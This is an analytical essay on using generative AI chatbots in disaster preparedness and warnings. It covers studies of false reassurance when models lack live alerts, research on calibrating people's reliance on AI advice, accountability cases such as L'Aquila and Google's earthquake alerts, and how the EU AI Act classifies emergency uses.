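A chatbot's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, and it can give either in a formal tone. In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 441 Florida residents talked to chatbots about preparing for hurricanes. People found a chatbot with a formal tone more credible than one with an informal tone, and those who found it credible were more inclined to seek information, share it and prepare.

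### Tests with real weather alerts

Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built Stormwise, an assistant that gives advice on severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen compared it with a version that had no access to official alerts. That version stated that no alerts were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) reports an experiment based on the incident. The experiment gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69 cases from October 2026 in which a US alert was in force and 32 in which none was, and varied the information and instructions the model received. An answer counted as *false reassurance* if it denied the alert or the danger while an alert was in force.

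| | False reassurance during an alert | Reported any danger when there was no alert | Reported moderate or worse danger when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alerts and full instructions** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Alerts and basic instructions** | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| **No alerts** | 38% | 97% | 47% |
| **No alerts, told to admit it** | 45% | 100% | 47% |

The model gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 dangerous cases, describing conditions as calm or saying there was no immediate threat, though it never repeated the Tucson error of stating that no alert existed. Without alerts, it could use only the current weather, and the sky can be clear hours before a flood. It also reported some danger in 31 of the 32 quiet cases, so a user could learn little from its answers about whether a warning was in force.

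Telling the model to disclose that it had no access to live alerts did not help. It did so in only 12 of 69 answers, and another 31 gave false reassurance. That is 45%, up from 38% without the instruction, though the rise could be due to chance. When the model had access to alerts, telling it to say plainly if there were none, and not to invent urgency, cut its false alarms from 88% to 31%. When Fadurudeen asked the model how to prepare in a named place and gave no other information, it always asked what the user was preparing for, which avoids false reassurance but gives someone in danger no help.

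The experiment also exposed two ordinary software faults. An early version of the data included ten tsunami warnings that turned out to be test messages, and Stormwise had no filter to keep it from presenting such tests as real. In three alert cases, the full system returned nothing, probably because the answer exceeded a length limit.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Fadurudeen judged all the answers alone, and wrote the final categories after a first pass had found false reassurance in 9% of the full system's answers. Under the new categories, the figure was zero. The alerts came from a few days in late October and included almost no tornadoes, hurricanes or fires. Still, these problems can't easily explain the wide gap between the results with alerts and those without.

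Access to the right data made a similar difference in *AI4Fire* (2026), which tested 35 models on wildfires. On questions about the contents of a database, the six main models scored at most 16% without access to it and at least 88.5% with a tool to search it. Models have less trouble with general knowledge. In *DisastQA* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on questions about technological disasters without reference material and 99.6% when given the right text.

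An official agency's chatbot can also lack live data. In May 2025, the California governor's office said that a new chatbot from Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, would offer "near-real-time emergency information". That July, The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reported that the chatbot misstated how fully crews had contained a fire, could not tell users about evacuation orders, and did not reliably list what to pack for an evacuation.

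Chatbots have clearly become better at answering questions about the day's news. It is harder to say whether they handle live warnings better than they did in July 2025, because none of the 2026 tests repeats an earlier emergency test. A more capable model might state more often that it has no access to alerts, but it still could not confirm that a warning was in force unless it received the warning.

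### How many people ask, and what they do with the answer

In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of US adults said they turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, while 36% went first to a news organisation they preferred, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. But search engines and social networks now contain chatbots, so people can read an AI's answer without choosing to ask for one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though the question changed slightly. These polls did not ask about disasters.

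Officials tend to warn people against unofficial sources in general. As Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, Mike Evans, the emergency manager for Mobile County, Alabama, told residents to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service (Duggins, 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*).

Three novice hikers from Roseville, California, used Google's Gemini chatbot to help plan a climb of Mount Shasta and had to be rescued (Williams (2026), in *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*). They carried too little food, reached the summit at 7:30 pm and got lost coming down in the dark, and one hurt a knee. Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, reports that they later blamed their poor preparation partly on relying on Gemini. Nick Meyers, who manages the US Forest Service's climbing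 centre on the mountain, gave them credit for doing some research but thought they "kind of turned their brains off". The case looks more like over-reliance than a plan with hidden faults, because they kept climbing when it was plainly getting late.

People also got lost on mountains before chatbots existed. Meyers's office handles about a dozen rescues a year and expected about as many in 2026. Peterson found no rise in search-and-rescue calls in Wyoming either, although the share of visitors to the state's Grand Teton National Park who used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in a year.

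### The case for letting AI write alerts

Alerts written by people are often poor, as Jeannette Sutton, a warning researcher at the University at Albany, told Congress in December 2025. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025) reports that only 8.5% of the emergency alerts US authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022 contained all five elements that Mileti and Peek recommend, such as the source and what to do.

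Jargon is another problem. Sutton and colleagues found that many people could not tell whether an "evacuation warning" or an "evacuation order" meant they should leave at once. Agencies get little training in avoiding such language. Before an agency can send alerts, one employee must take a two-hour online course and one must show they can send a test message. Later monthly tests check the software, and a message reading "Test, Test, Test" will pass. Many agencies still send 90-character alerts, although the system now allows 360 characters and fuller messages work better.

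Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example from a training simulation. After a train derailment, the alert announces a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT", sets up an "ERZ" for two numbered sectors and tells people there to "initiate SIP protocols". Few residents would know that SIP means shelter in place. The same alert could read:

> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking ammonia, a gas that can burn your lungs. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now. Close doors and windows and turn off fans and air conditioning. Do not drive away. Stay inside until we tell you it is safe.

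This version fits within 360 characters. A trained person could write it, but in an emergency that person may be answering phones and preparing messages for a dozen platforms, each with its own length limit. A language model can write all those versions from one set of facts within seconds. Snair runs an AI start-up for emergency managers and has an interest in the argument, but Sutton's figures support its premise.

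A model still needs instructions about what makes a good warning. *CrisiText* (2025), which describes models trained to write emergency messages, reports that written guidelines were essential for types of emergency missing from the training data. A second model that edited badly written warnings also gave promising results.

### How people respond to AI-written messages

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin compared AI-written and human-written advertisements about preparing for emergencies by running both on Facebook in February 2025, when a freeze was likely. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025), the AI-written ones caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, pointed out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare. That is reasonable, but the comparison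 did not show whether anyone prepared, and an advertisement gives people far more time to think than an alert does.

Agencies that use AI must also decide whether to say so, and research on other subjects has produced conflicting results. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in the person or organisation that had used it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether they were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

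These results may be compatible, because the first set of experiments measured trust in the sender and the second measured the effect of the message. People might think less of a county that uses AI and still follow its alert. The harm might come later, if their lower trust makes them less likely to follow the next one.

Survey evidence on emergencies is more encouraging. Cheng reports in *Building trust in AI during crises* that people in the United States and Britain wanted to know when AI had helped to write a crisis message, and that disclosure increased their trust, especially when the message emphasised human oversight. This fits the Chinese experiments in which people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, since an alert that an official has checked and signed is still a government warning.

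*To run or not to run* sets out an experiment with 420 people in which a hurricane alert, attributed to either an AI or a human, sends some of them to the wrong shelter address. The researchers predict that people will lose more trust in the AI than in the human after this mistake.

### The Isaias graphic

During Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a local emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic showing where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of especially strong wind. The graphic was meteorologically wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes this account to Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety and heard about the graphic from a meteorologist. Myers said that the manager had wanted people in the county to focus on the risk, and that the AI "did what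 he wanted it to do".

The manager had a sensible aim, but asking for a graphic that makes people take notice can produce one whether or not the science supports it. The public had no obvious reason to doubt this graphic, because it came from the kind of official source people are told to trust.

Most emergency management agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local departments. This is only their impression, since people who are breaking their employer's rules are hard to count. A ban may make matters worse if it leads staff to use chatbots privately, without training or anyone to check the results.

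Practitioners are divided. For *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026), Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. The participants suggested 40 uses for AI, including faster public warnings, but had little confidence in its accuracy and worried that it would weaken human judgement. Cheng found that communication professionals who used AI more often also saw greater risks in it. Agencies that want to buy an approved tool have little standard information about how well the products work, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026).

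The usual safeguard is for a person to review what the chatbot produces. But more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. The person who asks the chatbot for a graphic may be the only one available to check it, and may not be a meteorologist.

A draft that looks finished can also mislead a reviewer. For example, an alert can contain all five recommended elements and still name the wrong road. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 AI-written reports on five disasters with 121 that people wrote for aid organisations. For one cyclone, the best AI-written reports covered as many of the expected topics as the human ones. But across the three main disasters, the AI-written reports contained only 5% to 11% of that day's official figures. Most of their numbers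 matched social media posts, which contained few of the official figures, so the models may have copied numbers correctly from the wrong source.

### Which tasks suit a chatbot

The evidence best supports using a chatbot to reword facts that an official has established. In the ammonia example, the place, the hazard and the instruction to stay indoors came from the original alert, and an official could compare the two versions in under a minute. Nobody could have checked the Isaias graphic that way, because the chatbot supplied the meteorology as well as the presentation.

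For common hazards, a chatbot may add little to a good set of templates. Sutton's team built the Message Design Dashboard, which produces alerts for more than 50 hazards from wording the researchers tested with the public (University at Albany's *UAlbany Researchers Develop FEMA Dashboard to Support Emergency Alert Messaging*). More than 500 emergency managers trained with it, and their knowledge and skills improved. A chatbot is more useful when a hazard has no template or an agency has to send many versions of an alert at once.

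Translation is another promising use because some residents cannot follow warnings in English. But the Texas researchers found that AI struggled with regional variations and words that have no English equivalent. Agencies could reduce the risk by having fluent speakers check translated templates before the storm season.

People can reasonably ask a chatbot how to seal a room against gas or what a flood watch means, because the answers rarely change. The official alert is a much better guide to whether a warning is still in force. People can check a chatbot's report of a danger with the weather service in a minute or two, but if the chatbot reports that a danger has passed, they should stay where they are until they see the official cancellation and the time on it.

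## Whether design can match reliance to reliability

Someone who believes a chatbot's warning but checks its all-clear is relying on it selectively, which takes knowledge that many people lack. Designers have long tried to make this easier by building systems whose advice people follow only when it is right. Much of their work draws on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automatic systems. In one of its examples, a cruise ship's crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

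Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do and changes when its abilities change. A driver may trust a navigation app about the right amount on most trips to work, but the same level of trust may be far too much in a wildfire. Lee and See recommend showing users how well the system has performed in different conditions and how it reaches its results. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better than a complex one because people can understand it.

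### Measuring calibrated reliance

Testing a design requires measuring both the share of correct advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they reject. Either measure alone can mislead, since someone who follows all advice would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both figures for four versions of an interface to an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The table compares the plainest version with the richest.

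| | Plainest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice followed** | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| **Wrong advice followed** | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| **Wrong advice rejected** | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| **Gap between correct and wrong advice followed** | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |

People using the richer interface followed more of both the correct and the wrong advice, and were hardly any better at telling the two apart. They still made more correct decisions, about 67 in 100 instead of 62, because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have led to fewer correct decisions.

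For every 100 pieces of advice, people with the richer interface followed about seven more correct ones and two more wrong ones. That is a net benefit on an ordinary drive, when a wrong turn wastes five minutes. In a wildfire, the richer interface does more harm than good if following a wrong route is more than about three and a half times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

Participants in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also struggled to tell good advice from bad, choosing the treatments an AI had mentioned about as often when its advice was poor as when it was good. Picking a treatment close to a recommended one, rather than the exact one, helped limit the damage from poor advice. A driver can similarly accept an app's advice to leave but take a different road.

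These percentages count someone as following advice even if that person would have made the same choice without it. Raees and Papangelis found that most recent studies therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. This method works for hurricane forecasts, but people don't have time to make two decisions during an earthquake alert.

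### Stated probabilities

Researchers measure whether people act when the odds justify it, because a single night can't show whether a forecast of a 20% chance of ice was right or wrong. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) argued for giving people those odds. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which Joslyn supervised, describes experiments that support their argument.

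In the first, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 simulated winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting them cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Under the cost-loss rule, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 17%. Students who managed their budgets well earned a few real dollars.

Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of days out of 100. The fourth also got a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, which always followed the cost-loss rule. LeClerc scored each decision by its average cost at the true odds, so luck did not affect the result. The table covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

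| | Temperature only | With advice | With percentage | With days out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoidable cost per day** | $330 | $293 | $223 | $205 |
| **Trust in the forecasts, out of 5** | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| **Salted when the chance was just too low (10–16%)** | 30% | 22% | 10% | 21% |
| **Did not salt when the chance was just high enough (17–23%)** | 51% | 51% | 65% | 54% |

Students who saw probabilities, in either form, salted on 77% of the days that justified it and 16% of the days that did not. For the other students, the figures were 70% and 26%. Probabilities therefore helped students tell the two kinds of day apart, widening the gap between them from 44 points to 61. When the forecasts became half as accurate, students with probabilities salted more often, as they should have, while the others salted less.

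The result in the bottom row of the table suggests caution about using probabilities in disasters. Seeing a percentage mainly stopped people from salting needlessly, and it made them less likely to salt when the chance was only just high enough to justify it. Of the 155 students who saw probabilities, only two described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. The few who mentioned a cut-off put it at around 30% on average, nearly twice the correct level. A family that should leave home at a 2% chance of disaster could similarly decide to stay when told the chance is 5%.

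The students with advice did no better overall than those with only a temperature, although they could have made the best decision every day by following the computer's advice. In another experiment, LeClerc gave 178 students either a temperature alone or a temperature with both advice and a probability. Those who got both made better decisions, mostly because they salted unnecessarily less often. They failed to act at low probabilities about as often as the students with only a temperature.

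Probabilities made no significant difference for students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, and these students' decisions remained worse even after the forecasts improved. A weather service that introduces probabilities during a run of poor forecasts may get little benefit from them.

In *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, Mu, Kaplan and Dankers had 341 students decide over 60 rounds whether to pay to move goods out of a storm's way. Some saw only the colour of a Met Office-style warning, while others also saw how likely and how damaging the storm was. The extra information usually improved decisions and increased trust, but it did not always raise profits.

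Raees and Papangelis list showing users an AI system's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. This may not contradict the road-salting results. People can weigh a 70% chance of ice directly against the cost of salt, but when an AI system's answer has a 70% confidence rating, they still have to guess whether that answer is wrong.

### Explanations people can check

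LeClerc's students ignored good advice, and an experiment with 169 students tested whether explaining the advice would help. Neither of the two explanations tested significantly improved decisions or trust. Some students learned how the computer weighed the cost of salting against the penalty, and others learned why its advice would pay off over many days even if it was sometimes wrong.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites other research in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Similarly, when the robot in the virtual office displayed "This exit is closer", people followed it and nobody checked whether the exit was closer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without an AI's explanations.

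Explanations are more useful when people can test them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. They rated this evidence the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. Participants with more trust in the AI relied more on its explanations, so those who most needed the evidence may have been the least likely to look at it.

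Warren and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had to click a link to see a source, and did so only 22% to 28% of the time. An evacuation app should therefore show its evidence on the main screen. For example, a map of the fire marked "updated three hours ago" gives the driver a reason to look for smoke. A sentence explaining that the route avoids the fire is of little use, because the driver can't tell from it whether the app's information is old.

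### Second opinions

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the few measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. In the Chinese experiments, trust and the intention to take protective action also rose when government and AI warnings agreed.

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose two flood services each warn of 80% of floods and raise a false alarm on 10% of days without a flood. If their errors are independent, a household that waits for both warnings will act needlessly on 1% of those days instead of 10%, but it will be unprepared for 36% of floods instead of 20%. If one service repeats the other's forecast, waiting for both makes the household more confident but leaves both error rates unchanged. Someone who checks tomorrow's rain on Google Search and then asks Gemini may be getting both forecasts from the same weather model.

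Another approach is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's. *Does More Advice Help?* reports that measures like this, which make people think before accepting advice, significantly reduce over-reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further by collecting human and AI judgements separately and then combining them, so that neither influences the other. Forecasters could use this approach before each hurricane update, and county officials could use it before an evacuation decision. It is less practical for residents whose only knowledge of the storm comes from the forecast.

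### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

A system can step in only when someone seems to be relying on it too much, rather than giving everyone more information all the time. Okamura and Yamada tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), using a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or inspected a photograph themselves.

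The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather. When a thunderstorm began, its reliability fell to 50%, while people who inspected the photographs themselves were right about 86% of the time. A gauge on the screen showed everyone the drop. Most participants also got a prompt if they kept choosing the automatic inspection. Depending on the group, it was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon face on the drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

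Despite the thunder and the gauge, participants who got no prompt inspected only slightly more of the photographs themselves in the storm (22%) than in good weather (15%), a difference that could be due to chance. In the group that saw the written message, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The other prompts had smaller effects. The message group was also better than the group without prompts at telling damaged roads from sound ones. Its overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

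The result casts doubt on the idea that designers need only display a system's reliability. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually watching such displays can also add to people's workload, which is a particular drawback for someone driving through smoke.

However, the software in Okamura and Yamada's experiment prompted people only when they would have done better than the drone, so every prompt was good advice. The experiment shows that people obey well-timed prompts, but it did not test whether they would ignore mistaken ones. In addition, 78 of the 194 participants did not finish because they flew the drone off course.

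Such prompts would be hard to use in many disasters, because the software has to detect that its own advice has become unreliable. The navigation apps in Los Angeles in 2017 had too little information about the fire to do this. An app can still detect simpler problems, such as a lost connection or an evacuation map that nobody has updated for an hour, and prompt the driver then.

### Practice before an emergency

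People can also learn a system's limits before they need it. Lee and See cite research in which training helped air traffic controllers adjust their trust in a decision aid to its reliability in each situation. In a flight simulation, participants who took over a monitoring task from the automation for 10 minutes became much better at noticing its later failures.

Everyday use can lead people to trust a system too much if it includes only easy cases, as a commuter's trips with a navigation app may. A useful drill would include a failure, such as a route that leads to a closed road or an earthquake in which the phone gives no warning. The drill should not start with the failure, because Lee and See report that when a system performs badly at first, people can distrust it for a long time, even after it improves. People cope better with faults they can predict, and will use a faulty system if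 they know about the fault beforehand.

Most of this evidence comes from people who use a system repeatedly at work. Households may practise once a year and forget much of what they learned, so drills work best for simple lessons, such as taking cover at the first tremor without waiting for an alert.

### Climate RADAR and the evidence from disasters

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes Climate RADAR, one of the few attempts to combine several of these remedies in a disaster system. Climate RADAR estimates the risk in each area from data on the hazard, the people exposed and how vulnerable they are. A language model then writes advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. The system tags each recommendation with its data sources and uncertainty, logs the time and model version, and sends doubtful cases to a person for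 review.

Lim tested it on flash floods and heatwaves by replaying past events, running a pilot with one city and studying 52 users.

| | Usual system | Climate RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| **Took the recommended action** | 41.9% | 79.4% |
| **Time to respond** | 20.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| **Trust, out of 5** | 3.4 | 4.4 |

These are large improvements, and Lim rightly used what people did as the main measure, not how many alerts went out. But the baseline was easy to beat. In that simulation, people got a text message such as "Flood risk in your area", which leaves out most of what Mileti and Peek recommend, including what to do. A clear message written by a person might have produced much of the same gain.

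The main measures also omit how often people rejected a wrong recommendation. If the system sent residents to a flooded shelter and 79% went, its score for action would be just as high. The results therefore show that people followed Climate RADAR more, but not that they relied on it more appropriately.

City staff had worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, and Lim says the logs increased their trust. But Lim did not compare the system with and without logging, so another feature could have caused the increase. Logs are also more useful to people investigating a disaster afterwards than to a resident who has 10 minutes to leave.

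Older people and recent migrants initially acted less often than others, partly because they did not understand the terms or could not find the shelter. The most practical finding may be that simpler words, pictures and step-by-step directions cut the largest of these gaps from 15 percentage points to five.

Results from 52 volunteers and one city are enough to justify a larger trial, but not to predict how a whole population would behave in a flood. People in a simulation have no children to collect from school and no flooded car, and they know somebody is watching to see whether they act.

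Other research in the field offers little stronger evidence. Most of the 51 studies in Domfeh and Dancy's review cover tools for responders, conceptual frameworks or simulations. Many of their results measure only the software's performance, such as how accurately it sorts tweets, spots wildfires or assigns temporary housing. The review's section on trust includes Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiment, which did not involve a disaster. None of the studies the review describes measured whether members of the public in real danger followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Domfeh and Dancy conclude that researchers do not fully understand how well explanations work under stress, and call for tests in live use.

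### Seconds, hours and days

People with only seconds to act cannot compare sources, check the evidence or weigh a probability. For an earthquake alert they seldom need to, because taking cover takes so little effort that it is worth doing every time. The useful design work happens beforehand, in choosing the alert threshold, wording the instruction and running drills. Where acting is disruptive or expensive and there is no time to think, Lee and See suggest leaving some decisions to the automation. For example, a railway could let an earthquake alert slow its trains automatically, without asking each driver to judge the alert.

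A wildfire or flash flood may leave people minutes or a few hours to act. Short prompts and visible evidence look most promising here, because people can use both without stopping for long. Even a brief pause can help people catch an AI's errors, and Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving them more time when the AI is less confident. A navigation app could give directions immediately when it has recent fire data, and ask the driver to look for smoke when it does not. Checking a second source is worthwhile if it takes a minute, but not if jammed phone lines would cause a long delay.

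Probabilities and independent second opinions are most useful when a hurricane is days away. The forecast should still include a recommendation, such as "There is a 10% chance that the sea will flood your street, which is high enough that you should leave." LeClerc's results suggest that some people will hear only the low number and stay. Households could guard against this by deciding before hurricane season what chance of flooding would make them leave, while they have time to weigh the cost of leaving against what they could lose by staying.

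## Who answers for machine advice that fails

A household that decides in advance to leave at a certain chance of flooding still needs to know how often the forecasts are right. Often only the system's operator has records of the warnings it failed to send, and if the operator keeps them private, people will go on relying on the system.

Blame also affects what officials tell the public. Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame, and a missed flood brings *m* times as much of it as a false alarm. If the probability of a flood is *p*, staying silent costs the official *p* × *m* on average and warning costs 1 − *p*. The official will therefore warn when

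*p* > 1 / (1 + *m*)

Suppose a family should leave when the chance of a flood reaches 2%. An official who is trying to minimize blame will warn them at that point only if a missed flood brings 49 times as much blame as a false alarm. If both errors bring equal blame, the official will wait until a flood is more likely than not. If a missed flood brings 999 times as much, the official will warn at a 0.1% chance, and the family will hear many warnings that it should ignore. An official who fears prosecution for anything said in public may prefer to say nothing.

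### Two disclosures

The US Geological Survey cancelled its false earthquake alert of 4 December 2025 within minutes. Later that day it blamed its automatic system, according to Reuters' *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* (2025). Six days after the alert, five members of Congress wrote to the agency to ask why several stations had reported shaking that never happened and what safeguards check unusual readings (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They also asked how the agency was working with local emergency managers and what criteria it uses to decide whether to send an alert.

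USGS published a technical account on 13 January 2026, nearly six weeks after the alert. In it, USGS explained the faulty readings and inadequate safeguards, which answered the first question and part of the second. The account did not give the criteria for sending alerts, describe any work with emergency managers or estimate how many phones had received the message. USGS also told the public that the investigation was continuing and the repairs were unfinished, which is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the next alert.

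Google took much longer. In 2023 it told the BBC that its earthquake warning system had "performed well" in the Türkiye earthquakes that February. More than two years later, its researchers reported in the journal *Science* that the system had properly warned few people. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC, "I'm really frustrated that it took so long," and pointed out that people had died. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, called openness about the system's performance "absolutely critical".

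Google replied that every earthquake warning system struggles to tune its software for large earthquakes, and that it improves its own after each one. It also says that its alerts supplement national systems rather than replace them. The difficulty of tuning for large earthquakes is a fair defence of the error, but it does not explain the delay. Simulating the earthquake again with new software and publishing the results in a journal take time, but within days Google could presumably have counted the alerts it had sent.

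Google's eventual account was in one way fuller than the American agency's, because it compared the number of alerts sent with the number of people who needed one. Google's researchers were also more forthcoming about the Marmara earthquake of April 2025, publishing figures on missed alerts within about a year. But the company had not told the BBC how its system performed in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, and The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* noted that the company had released no public data on the system's performance there.

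The two errors also differed in how easily outsiders could discover them. Anyone in California whose phone went off could find out the same morning that there had been no earthquake, so USGS could not have hidden its mistake. *Incident 1303* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, records the false alert. Such a register can collect errors that people notice, but nobody outside Google could count the alerts Google had not sent. A legal duty to report failures would therefore do more good for missed events than for false alarms.

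### The L'Aquila trials

Italian courts have already had to decide who was to blame for a wrong message before a disaster. In early 2009, small tremors worried residents of L'Aquila, a town in the mountains east of Rome. The Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, met on 31 March to discuss the tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told the public there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving the pressure.

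This was bad seismology, because it would take about 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, the magnitude of the earthquake that struck the town on 6 April. More than 300 people died. According to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, victims' relatives said such reassurances had persuaded many residents to stay in their homes.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. According to Physics World, the trial judge, Marco Billi, wrote that they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of civil protection. The court found them guilty of negligently downplaying the risk (Mackinnon, 2014), though many people abroad thought it had punished scientists for failing to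 predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. It acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not over the other 13 (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). A year later, Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). According to a 2015 blog post by dannyboston, which draws on a ScienceInsider report, the judges treated him differently because he had wrongly reassured the public, whereas the scientists had said only that the chance of a major earthquake remained the same.

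Romolo Como, who led the prosecution, told Eos after the 2014 appeal that it seemed "simplistic" to put all the responsibility for public communication on De Bernardinis and his department. His objection is reasonable, because residents could not know what the experts had said in their meeting, and the experts were well placed to correct a false statement about it. Still, the final rulings gave scientists a workable rule. They can report an uncertain risk without being held responsible for the harm an earthquake causes, as long as they do not tell people they are safe.

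International bodies had warned that the risk of litigation might deter scientists from advising governments, according to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*. The acquittals should have eased that fear, but they came only after the six experts had spent three years fighting their convictions.

A chatbot that wrongly reports the end of a tsunami warning gives the same kind of false reassurance that De Bernardinis gave. It is much less clear who would stand trial, since no official chose the words and the company that built the chatbot may never have seen them.

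### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk it poses, lists some emergency uses as *high-risk*. These include AI that evaluates emergency calls, sends out police, firefighters or ambulances, decides which calls they answer first, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Providers of high-risk systems have to meet extra requirements meant to make the systems accurate and safe. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of systems that are and aren't on the list.

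| Use of AI | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| **Ranking emergency calls by urgency** | High-risk |
| **Predicting a wildfire's path and recommending where to send crews** | High-risk |
| **Helping to position firefighters before a likely fire, if analysts and a commander confirm the plan** | On the list, but exempt |
| **Transcribing emergency calls without ranking them** | Outside |
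| **Forecasting disasters, with no role in dispatch** | Outside |

A flood forecast is therefore high-risk if it determines where ambulances go, but not if it only helps residents decide whether to leave. The draft does not address public warnings separately, but they also seem to fall outside the provision, which is about calls, dispatch and patients. This is odd, because a dispatcher may be able to correct a bad recommendation, while a family may have nobody to correct a bad forecast.

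None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). They were postponed partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

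The exclusion of forecasts also affects disclosure. The Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents concerns high-risk systems, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A company whose public forecast or alert failed would therefore probably have no duty to report it under these rules. The Decoder describes the detection software behind Google's earthquake alerts as classic signal processing, so the alerts may not count as AI under the Act at all.

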